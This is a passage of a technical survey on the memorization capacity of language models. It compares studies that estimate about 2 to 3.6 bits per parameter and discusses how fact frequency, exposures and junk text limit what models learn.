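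They then prove that any memory needs at least N·log₂ M bits to answer N questions with complete certainty when each answer is one of M equally likely options. This is the same as the counting limit. The simple grid still works when each parameter is rounded to a few bits, a number that grows at most logarithmically with the number of facts. Its total is therefore about N bits up to logarithmic factors, the same as for the √N construction. The two constructions divide the bits differently among parameters, and neither gets below the limit.

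The way real models are trained is another reason to prefer the associative memory as a picture of them. One step of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting parameters, is enough to produce the simple grid, whereas Nichani and colleagues call the √N constructions unwieldy and say they can't be learned at limited precision.

They also trained small transformers on a task in which the model has to find a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. The number of facts a model could learn with at least 99 percent accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters, across many model shapes. With 1,024 facts, a larger attention layer could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer, and the reverse, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the subject and the relation.

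In the proofs, the random directions don't count toward the size of the memory. That is fair, because they were fixed before the facts and carry no information about them. In a real model, training also adjusts the embedding table, so the table becomes part of the memory. Basareh and colleagues report that the width a model needs grows only logarithmically with the number of facts, but the embedding table in their experiments also grows.

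The logarithmic factors that such a theorem ignores can also be large. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a result that holds only "up to logarithmic factors" is too imprecise to show whether a parameter in a trained model holds a tenth of a bit or several bits, and we have to measure this instead.

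## Measuring how many bits a trained model stores

Researchers use a trained model's predictions to estimate how much it stores, because nobody can read the facts directly off its parameters. By the counting argument, if having the model lets someone record randomly drawn data in B fewer bits, the parameters must hold at least about B bits of information about that data. Experiments on facts have found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, and experiments on random strings of tokens have found about 3.6.

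### Two bits per parameter on invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li use the loss, the quantity that training reduces, to measure how well a model predicts the names and values in its training biographies. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is log₂(1/p), the number of bits still needed to record the token once the model's prediction is known.

The procedure has four steps:

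1. Train a GPT-2 model from random starting parameters on the biographies, until every fact has had 1,000 exposures.
2. For each person, add up the loss on the tokens of the name, and separately the loss on the tokens of the six values. Leave out the words around them.
3. Subtract each sum from the number of bits that the name or the values would take without the model.
4. Add up the differences for all the people and divide by the number of parameters.

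If the losses are averages over the N people, the total before the division is

stored bits = N·(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N·(log₂ S₀ − value loss)

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, so log₂ N₀ is 27.3 bits, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of values, so log₂ S₀ is 47.6 bits. A model that has memorized a million people perfectly has a value loss of zero, but its name loss is still 19.9 bits because any of the million people could come next. The formula then gives 7.3 + 47.6 = 54.9 bits per person, which matches the number of bits in the data.

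A model can get partial credit for a fact. If it gives the true birth city a probability of 1/4, its loss is 2 bits, so it is credited with 5.6 of the city's 7.6 bits. A model that gives all 200 cities equal probability gets no credit. If a model confidently predicts the wrong city and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 10,000, its loss is 13.3 bits, and the 5.7 bits above 7.6 count against it.

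Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on data sets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. Models recalled the facts almost perfectly when their data set contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. The best models at each data set size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer did slightly worse.

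Describing the million invented people takes about 55 million bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 27 million parameters. For near-perfect recall, it is safer to assume 1.8 bits per parameter, which requires about 30 million. If 2.3 bits per parameter is the true maximum, no model with fewer than 24 million parameters could store everything. At 16 bits each, 27 million parameters take up about 55 megabytes, eight times as much as the facts.

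The figure changes little when the facts take a different form. In the data set with ID codes, the peak stayed at 2 or slightly above for all the list and entry lengths that Allen-Zhu and Li tried, and for 1 to 50 attributes. It was slightly lower with the biographies that LLaMA2 had rewritten, probably because the models also used some capacity for the irrelevant details LLaMA2 had added.

A model that can complete "Anya Briar Forger was born on" may still fail to answer a question about her birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li checked for this by training each model a little further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asking it about the other half. The models answered about as accurately as they completed the original sentences, except for those right at the limit of their capacity, which did worse by a factor of 1.2.

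Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored nearly as many bits as models trained on varied wordings, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found that questions retrieve almost none of the facts from models trained on fixed biographies. The bit count alone therefore doesn't show that a user could retrieve the facts.

Some choices behind the figure of 2 bits per parameter are debatable. The biographies use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and Allen-Zhu and Li leave the unused rows of the embedding table out of the parameter count, which reduces GPT-2 small from 124 million parameters to 88 million. This seems fair, since those tokens never appear, but dividing by the published 124 million gives 1.4 bits per parameter instead of 2.

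The evidence is also thinner for the largest sets. One run on 10 million people kept 64 processors busy for 8.5 days. From 2 million people up, Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained only one size of model per set at 1,000 exposures, chosen to have a load of about 2. Those runs show that large models can reach 2 bits per parameter, but not whether a different model could have stored more. (With only 100 exposures, the peak falls to about 1 bit.)

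Finally, the measure excludes the English sentence patterns that the model also has to learn, so the parameters must store somewhat more than 2 bits each on average.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter on random strings

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "unintended memorization", the information a model holds about its specific training data, from "generalization", what it has learned about the process that produces such data. Correct output alone doesn't show which is responsible, since a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen that line in training or may be able to multiply.

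They measure unintended memorization by comparing the trained model with a reference that captures the general patterns. For a text x,

unintended memorization = log₂(1/p_ref(x)) − log₂(1/p(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference gives to the text, and p(x) is the probability from the trained model or from the reference, whichever is higher. The result can't be negative. If a passage takes 200 bits to record with the reference and only 50 with the trained model, the model has memorized 150 bits of it.

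To measure a model's capacity, Morris and colleagues used data with no general patterns. Each string has 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token takes 11 bits and each string takes 704. The reference gives every token an equal probability, and any better prediction by the model must come from having stored the string.

They trained GPT-2-style models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total number of memorized bits leveled off. The highest total across set sizes is the estimate of a model's capacity. This estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, leveled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000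 strings.

Measured capacity varied around the summary figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, models at 16-bit precision averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment at 32-bit precision, the average rose to 3.83. Doubling the size of each parameter raised capacity by only 9 percent, so most of the additional bits were not used to store the strings.

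Like the biography figure, 3.6 is a lower estimate of what the parameters could hold, because training may not find the best values for them. Training also slows when a model has far too much to learn. When training stopped, one model had reached only about 80 percent of its plateau with 4 million strings and about 55 percent with 8 million. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have raised both figures.

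They then used real text, in 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They removed duplicates carefully, and one of their reference models was larger and trained on much more of the collection. As the training set grew, unintended memorization first rose and then fell. The loss on new text rose as the number of bits in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the set exceeded that capacity, a pattern known as double descent.

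Morris and colleagues mention one theory that a model with spare capacity can reduce its loss by storing each passage separately. Once that capacity is full, the model can reduce its loss further only by learning patterns that many passages share. This works for grammar and stock phrases, but not for arbitrary facts, which have no shared pattern.

Part of the fall in memorization comes from the measure itself. A small model trained on a large dataset predicts many passages worse than the larger reference model does. Those passages count as zero, even if the small model has stored something about them.

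The real-text experiment is also a reason to be cautious about tests based on completion, because with a large enough training set, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

### The smallest model that recalls every fact

Basareh and colleagues instead fix a set of facts and search for the smallest model that can recall all of them. Each fact is a random triple of an entity, an attribute and a value, where the value is another entity. Every entity and attribute has its own token. The model receives an entity and an attribute and must rank the right value first. With three attributes and between 15 and 16,640 entities, the sets contain 45 to 49,920 facts.

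The search starts with a one-layer model of width 32. If the model learns every fact, the researchers keep halving the width until it fails, then narrow down the smallest width that works. Each run has 40,000 training steps after a warm-up, and every step uses every fact. To succeed, the model must get all the facts right for 50 steps in a row. For each set of facts, the researchers also search for the best training settings, such as the learning rate, with 60 trials for each of two ways of lowering the rate over time.

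An advantage of this procedure is that it doesn't require interpreting probabilities. A model that gives every right answer completely describes the table, so the counting limit applies to it directly.

The smallest width turned out to be 3.3 on average for 45 facts and 19 for 49,920. An elevenhundredfold increase in the number of facts required less than six times the width. Basareh and colleagues fit the results with

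d = 2.756·ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where d is the width and N is the number of facts. A power law fits about as well up to 6,240 facts, and only the larger sets rule it out. As a check, they also fixed the width and searched for the largest set of facts it could hold. The results differed from the formula by up to 35 percent, but again only logarithmic growth with an offset fit them.

This result is possible only if the model also stores facts outside its attention and feed-forward layers. At width 19, those layers have 4,617 parameters. The 49,920 facts take 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. Storing them all in those layers would require 152 bits per parameter, far more than even a 32-bit number can hold.

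The rest of the space is in the embedding table. It has a row of 19 numbers for each of the 16,643 tokens, or about 316,000 parameters, which is 99 percent of the model. When Basareh and colleagues count everything, the capacity is close to 2 bits per parameter again:

| Facts | Smallest width | Embedding table's share of parameters | Bits per parameter, layers only | Bits per parameter, whole model |
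|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

At the six largest sizes, from 1,560 facts up, the whole-model figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19.

The logarithm comes from the number of bits needed to specify each value. Each of the 16,640 entities has three facts with 14-bit values, so each entity requires 42 bits. Each entity also has its own row of 19 numbers, which works out to 2.2 bits per number. If the number of entities doubles, each value takes one more bit, so each row has to hold three more bits. That takes one or two more numbers per row, which is about what the experiments found. Since the table also has twice as many rows, the total number of parameters slightly more than doubles.

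Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a transformer can work this way. In their construction, each entity's row contains all of its values side by side, and a small feed-forward network picks out the value for the requested attribute. The width only has to grow logarithmically with the number of entities, though they note that the total parameter count is similar to that of other designs. They found something close to this in trained models. When they replaced the entities' rows with suitable new ones and left the feed-forward network unchanged, the model could recall an entirely new set of facts, so the network had learned to select values from the table, where the facts themselves were stored.

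A capacity of about 2 bits per parameter doesn't depend on such a large table. Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while changing the mix of entities and attributes. With 9,216 entities and one attribute, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 attributes, the table had only 192 rows, and the model needed a width of 45. About three-quarters of that model's parameters were in the layers, and its capacity works out to 1.8 bits per parameter. In another experiment, they held the width at 8 and added layers. The largest set of facts the model could learn grew from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with 16, and the capacity, calculated the same way, was between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth.

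Basareh and colleagues attribute the difference between their logarithmic growth and the linear growth in earlier studies to longer training and better-chosen settings. Both matter, since when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as the three-quarters power of the number of facts, and the models had to be much larger. But the capacities reported by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Morris and colleagues include the embedding table. When it is included in the new experiments, the total also grows nearly in proportion to the number of facts, or slightly faster.

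The experiments are small, with at most about 321,000 parameters in the main series. They also give every entity its own token, which is unrealistic because real models build most names from several tokens. Basareh and colleagues note that they haven't tested whether the logarithmic growth would hold with a table of fixed size. They also require perfect recall, so a run fails if the model misses a single fact. Models take longer to train the closer they are to the minimum width, so longer training might show that slightly smaller models can also succeed.

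One of their results may not fit the 2-bit pattern. OLMo-3, a newer architecture, learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of 14.3. OLMo-3 would then store about 5.3 bits per parameter if it uses one embedding table for both input and output, as their GPT-2 does, or about 2.7 if it uses two.

### Repeating the measurements

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) have since confirmed the random-string figure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then on the same kind of random strings. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps on the strings, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, which is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. As a control, Tan and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 strings that were not in its training data, and it appeared to have memorized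 less than a quarter of a bit of each.

They mainly studied adapters, small sets of new parameters that developers train on top of an existing model while its own parameters stay fixed. On the same 2.2-million-parameter model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each differed only in where the parameters were. The one in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, the one in the attention layers stored 2.03, and the one spread over both stored 2.99. An artificial prompt with about the same number of parameters, placed in front of the text, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter. Bits per parameter is therefore an average over a particular model, and the parameters in one part may hold much more than those in another.

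*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* also applied the biography test to models that run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites the result that looping does not raise capacity above roughly 2 bits per parameter.

Two other experiments from 2026 found much lower figures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, showing them some strings far more often than others. Capacity was again proportional to the number of parameters, but was only about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models.

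This estimate counts a string as memorized, and worth 100 bits, once the model predicts 90 percent of its digits correctly. Strings below the threshold count as zero bits, even if the model predicts most of their digits correctly. But if exactly 90 percent of a string's digits are right and nothing shows which ones are wrong, the predictions supply only about 53 bits of information. All the models used the same learning rate, and the loss was still falling when training ended, so the true capacity could well be higher.

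In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured capacity to study when small models stop memorizing arithmetic and start computing it. They trained two-layer transformers on random four-token inputs, each with a random 6.8-bit label, and counted only the bits in the labels. The models stored 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95 percent interval from 0.766 to 0.825. They had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Training included strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Both may interfere with memorization. Song and Ye don't present the figure as an upper limit for the architecture.

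The experiments differ in both the data and the scoring:

| Study | What the model learned | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies and ID codes | Reduction in loss on names and values | About 2, at most 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, one token per entity | All values, if every answer is right | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger sets |
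| Morris and colleagues | Random strings worth 704 bits | Reduction in loss on all tokens | 3.51 at 16 bits, 3.83 at 32 bits |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings worth 704 bits | Reduction in loss on all tokens | 3.95 with all parameters trained |
| *Meta-memorization* | Random strings worth 100 bits | Whole strings, at 90 percent accuracy | About 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels worth 6.8 bits | Reduction in loss on labels | 0.785 |

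### Why 2 and 3.6 differ

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different quantities, although Li describes 3.6 as a refinement of 2 and works with a range of 2 to 4. The choice of figure greatly affects any calculation. A model for the million invented people would need 27 million parameters at 2 bits but only 15 million at 3.6. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their figure from the loss and tested quantization in a separate experiment, although Morris and colleagues say the figure came from quantization.

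Differences in how the two studies count bits and parameters explain little of the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the lists of possible values for the biographies, but these are too short to matter for a million people. Both studies count the embedding table. The biography figure excludes the table's rows for unused tokens, which raises it, so including them would widen the gap. The embedding table's share of the parameters doesn't seem to matter either. In the narrowest one-layer model that Morris and colleagues trained, the table has about 82 percent of the parameters, and the model stored 3.93 bits per parameter.

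Model size and numerical precision don't seem to explain the difference between the two studies' results either. Both studies included models with between 1 million and 20 million parameters, and both teams trained at 16-bit precision. Allen-Zhu and Li tried two different 16-bit formats and got nearly identical results.

Training length doesn't account for the difference, although Tan and colleagues showed that longer training raises the measured capacity. Their model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, when it had seen each string at most about 340 times. The biography models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, and Basareh and colleagues got no more than 2.2 in their main series after as many as 40,000.

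Better training settings are also an unlikely explanation, because Basareh and colleagues searched for them much more thoroughly than Morris and colleagues did and found a lower capacity. A similar search might raise the figure for biographies or strings, but nobody has reported one.

The remaining possible cause is the data. The English sentences around the facts can't be the main cause, because the bare triples of Basareh and colleagues have none and still give about 2 bits per parameter. There is also evidence against an effect of length. Allen-Zhu and Li tested values of up to 50 chunks, the longest of which take at least 166 bits each, and the peak was still about 2. Length might have mattered because a model has to recognize one person among many to retrieve the 7.6 bits of a birth city, whereas it can recognize a random string from its first few tokens and then recall hundreds of bits.

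So the kind of data is the best remaining explanation, but it was reached by elimination, and the studies differ in several ways at once. None of them trained the same model, with the same settings and scoring, on both facts and random strings. Until someone does, 2 bits per parameter is the better figure for estimating how many facts a model can hold, because it comes from experiments on facts. The experiments on random strings show that a transformer can store more than 2 bits per parameter.

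### Two labels per weight in a perceptron

The number 2 also appears in a much older result about the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum is positive. Morris and colleagues trace its capacity of 2 bits per weight to work by Thomas Cover in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner in 1988.

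Suppose a perceptron with 100 weights has to learn random yes-or-no labels for random inputs. Weights that get every label right almost certainly exist for 150 inputs and almost certainly don't for 250. The change comes at 200 inputs, where exactly half of all possible labelings have a solution. Each label carries one bit, so the capacity is 200 bits, or 2 bits per weight.

In this proof the weights can have unlimited precision, and the capacity is still only 2. Similarly, Morris and colleagues saw only a small gain when they went from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters. But the perceptron result is for the best possible weights of a single unit with yes-or-no answers, whereas the figure of 2 bits per parameter for facts was measured in trained networks with many layers. No proof connects the two numbers, and a transformer can exceed 2 bits per parameter when it learns random strings.

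## Allowing for how often each fact appears in training

Two bits per parameter is an upper limit, and a model may never store a rare fact. Allen-Zhu and Li reached that limit by showing their models every fact 1,000 times, but most facts on the web appear far less often. A model may lack a fact because its parameters have no room for it or because training did not present it often enough. To tell which, an experimenter can train the same model on the same facts for longer. If it then recalls more of them, its parameters had room.

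### A hundred exposures instead of a thousand

With 100 exposures of each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The same kinds of model stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so the models trained with 100 exposures had not learned as much as they could store.

Storing the facts about the million invented people takes about 27 million parameters after 1,000 exposures, but about 55 million after 100. After only 100 exposures, the smaller model would store roughly half of the bits. A developer could store the rest by doubling the model's size or training it ten times as long.

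One pass through the training text can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia could present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, a million times. The same pass might present a minor novelist's birthdate twice.

Some designs also stored less than others when training was short. At 1,000 exposures, the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about as much as GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 without any feed-forward layers. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, and more than 1.5 times as much as the model without feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li traced LLaMA's deficit mainly to its gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of comparisons together and are harder to train. The gaps at 100 exposures reflect slower learning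 rather than lower capacity, but a test at 100 exposures alone could not distinguish the two.

### Junk text and source labels

Real training text also contains a great deal that nobody needs a model to remember, such as product serial numbers. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one-eighth of the training tokens from the usual biographies and seven-eighths from biographies of 100 million other invented people, which served as junk. They kept the useful facts at 100 exposures, so training took eight times as long. With 200,000 useful people, the mixture has about 140 million junk biographies, or 1.4 for each junk person. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.)

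The useful facts appeared exactly as often as before, but the models stored about 20 times less of them. The table converts the reported losses into bits, counting 100 exposures without junk as 1 bit per parameter:

| Rest of the training text | Exposures of useful facts | Useful bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Junk | 100 | 0.05 |
| Junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| Junk | 600 | 0.67 |
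| Junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Junk, with useful text labeled | 100 | 0.5 |
| Junk, with useful text labeled | 300 | 1 |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | 1 |

More exposures recover most of the loss, so it was largely due to incomplete learning. Even so, 1,000 exposures amid junk gave less than half of the 2 bits they gave without it. Highly repetitive text did no harm, presumably because the models soon memorized the 1,000 people it described and then had little more to learn from it.

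The label was a single special token at the start of every useful biography, like a wikipedia.org tag before every Wikipedia paragraph. The models had no information about what the token meant, but it cut the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. For the million people, these ratios imply about 1.1 billion parameters with unlabeled junk and 110 million with labels. Both figures are rough extrapolations because the ratios may change with the size of the set.

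### Company records and Wikidata

In 2024, Lu and colleagues used their table of companies to measure how repetition affects the number of real facts a model learns. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of triples it could learn with about 95 percent accuracy. For a fixed number of exposures, capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters outside the embedding table predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

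For a model of fixed size, capacity followed

C = C\* − α·exp(−β·E)

where E is the number of exposures, C\* is the ceiling, and α and β are fitted constants. Each further exposure closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Capacity leveled off at about 1,000 exposures, the number that Allen-Zhu and Li used. Lu and colleagues then trained a model on 1.1 times as many facts as the ceiling allowed, and even 3,000 exposures were not enough for it to learn them all accurately. This model was short of memory. With fewer than 35 exposures, models could memorize almost nothing accurately, which was a shortage of learning.

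They used a similar line for Wikidata to estimate that memorizing all of its roughly 15 billion triples would take about 1 trillion parameters, excluding the embedding table, and 100 exposures to each triple. At the time, they called storing all public facts this way almost implausible. That size is less remarkable now, since Li has tested a released model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it would still be unusual to train a model on every obscure triple 100 times.

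The estimate extrapolates from models with at most half a billion parameters and equals 67 parameters per triple. At 1 bit per parameter, 67 parameters could store everything about one of the invented people, including the name. Either the average Wikidata triple takes far more bits than a birthdate, or these models stored much less per parameter than Allen-Zhu and Li's.

### Counting documents in real training text

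Outside such experiments, nobody controls how often a fact appears in a model's training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated this frequency in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used software to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

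BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about ten relevant training documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

Human annotators who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether a model's accuracy depends on having relevant documents in its training data. They chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the relevant documents, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what was left. It was much less accurate on common facts than a model trained on the full text. Accuracy on rare facts changed little, because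 the model trained on the full text had rarely answered those questions correctly either.

Some of these results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models memorized almost nothing with fewer than 35 exposures. The conflict is sharper if we count only the useful documents. In a sample of 300 of the counted documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may amount to three or four real exposures. But BLOOM was several hundred times larger than Lu and colleagues' largest model, and some trivia answers are easy to guess. Lu and colleagues also counted a set of facts only if the model recalled about 95 percent of it, so a model that recalled a quarter would have scored zero.

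Collecting more text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

They also plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its size, and the points fell close to a straight line. Extending the line to human accuracy gives more than 10¹⁸ parameters, though their introduction mentions 10¹⁵. Both numbers are too far outside the measured range to use as forecasts. The near-linear trend is more informative, because a simple model of fact frequencies can produce it.

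### The frequency cutoff

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how knowledge on the web follows a steep power law, in which a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. In a simple power law, a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common fact appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

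Storing one bit of a fact reduces the loss by one bit each time the fact comes up, so storing a bit of a common fact reduces the total loss more than storing a bit of a rare one. The best way to use a limited memory is therefore to store facts from most to least common until it is full. The rank of the last fact stored is the model's cutoff.

Suppose there are 10 million facts, and the fact with rank k appears 10 million / k times in training. Each fact takes 20 bits, and the model stores 2 bits per parameter, so each fact needs ten parameters. If memory is the only limit, we get:

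| Parameters | Facts that fit | Accuracy if questions follow frequency | Accuracy if every fact is equally likely to come up | Exposures of the rarest fact that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 72% | 1% | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 86% | 10% | 10 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If people ask about facts as often as the text mentions them, each tenfold increase in model size adds about 14 percentage points of accuracy, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k grows with the logarithm of k. This assumes that the frequency of facts falls as 1/k. If every fact is equally likely to come up, accuracy rises in proportion to size. If frequencies fall faster than 1/k, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

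The last column shows accuracy if a model needs at least 100 exposures to learn a fact. The model with 10 million parameters has room for a million facts, but only the first 100,000 appear often enough. It therefore answers 72 percent of questions, the same as a model a tenth of its size. In this example, memory is the limit only up to a million parameters, after which the remaining facts appear too rarely for a larger model to learn them.

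### When facts cross the cutoff together

In the example, a growing model adds facts one rank at a time, so its accuracy rises smoothly. Facts with equal frequencies should all cross the cutoff at about the same point, making accuracy jump. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such a jump. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and invented biographies in which every person appeared equally often.

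Gu and colleagues found that a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the training text. Its accuracy climbed steadily only when the share rose above 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had near-zero accuracy when the share was 30 percent or less and 80 percent accuracy when it was 40 percent. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers fixed the share and increased the size of the model.

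Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20 percent of the text, each person appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training, yet the model still recalled almost nothing. It should have had plenty of room, since a model of this size could hold about 140 million bits, and the biographies contained about 15 million apart from the names if the lists of possible values were as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

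Gu and colleagues explain the result as competition for memory, which they compare to packing a knapsack. Web text has so many recurring patterns that storing more of them always reduces the loss further. A model with little memory reduces its loss more by storing those patterns than by storing facts about a person who seldom comes up. A larger model has room for the most useful patterns, so each further bit used for web text reduces the loss by less, and at some size storing the biographies reduces it more. By this argument, the share of biographies needed in the training data falls as a power of model size. In the two experiments above, text about each person had to make up roughly one token in a million for the smaller model and one in three million for the larger.

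Allen-Zhu and Li found that more exposures largely made up for the effect of junk, but here 3,000 exposures did not. The difference in filler text probably explains this. Storing a junk biography that never recurs doesn't improve later predictions, so such junk slows learning without permanently taking up memory. Patterns in web text keep recurring, so storing them improves predictions throughout training. Lu and colleagues saw a milder version of this competition for memory when a model trained to classify product reviews as well as recall companies memorized fewer of the company facts.

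This makes it risky to extrapolate from small experiments. Gu and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1 percent of the training tokens for OLMo 2, a recent open model. A small model might learn nothing from a source that a larger model would learn well.

### Why larger models keep rarer facts

The numerical example assumed that a fact needs the same number of exposures in every model. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained small networks on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task consisted of features of decreasing strength, and a network of width N had room for N features. They proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest products of frequency and strength.

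For example, suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one 5 percent, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying frequency by strength gives 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06 for the common task's first four features and 0.05 for the rare task's first. The rare task's main feature therefore ranks fifth, so a network needs a width of at least 5 to hold anything about that task. In the experiments, ten times more training did not lower the loss further, although the networks could have learned any one of the tasks alone.

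They then withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and brought it back in concentrated batches, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next, because training on the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks almost completely, so training on those tasks changed the parameters only slightly, and what the networks learned about the rare task built up. Too little memory can therefore limit how much a network learns about a rare task.

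Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. These were not arbitrary facts, but later training can also overwrite facts. One of Lu and colleagues' models could recall 76 percent of a set of book authors after training only on that set, but none of them after further training on the longitudes of companies.

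The form of later training also affects how well a model retains a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested a model that learned one of 24 facts and then ten more. The model could still answer questions about the earlier fact 8 to 9 percent of the time when each later fact came as one statement repeated many times, and 44 to 48 percent of the time when each came as varied examples. It often still gave the original statement a raised probability when it could no longer answer questions about it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost all information about the fact.

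The studies disagree about how difficulty affects what a model learns. Huang and colleagues found that small models neglect complex tasks. Lu and colleagues compared one model that learned two kinds of fact with two half-size models that each learned one kind. The single model did better on the harder kind and worse on the easier kind. Lu and colleagues call an attribute hard if models memorize fewer of its values, whereas Huang and colleagues measure difficulty by how many features a task needs. We can't tell from either result how a model would divide its memory between equally common facts that differ in how many bits they contain.

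### Leaving facts out so that more fit

If facts compete for memory and exposures, a model may learn more of them from a shorter list. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, it gets fewer of them right than its capacity allows. This could happen, for example, if the model stores only part of every fact. Storing half the bits of everyone's birthdate would give almost no correct dates, while the same memory could hold complete birthdates for half the people.

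The problem is worse when fact frequencies follow a power law. *Cram Less to Fit More* therefore proposes selecting training text by its loss alone, to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. According to PulseAugur's *Apple research*, a machine-written summary of the work, a small GPT-2 trained this way memorized 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a model ten times its size.

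In the numerical example, 98 million of the 167 million mentions go to the 10,000 most common facts. Capping those facts at 1,000 exposures each would free 88 million mentions. If a developer used them to repeat or reword text about rarer facts, the number of facts with at least 100 exposures could rise from 100,000 to about 1.2 million. A model could then grow to about 12 million parameters before exposures became the limit.

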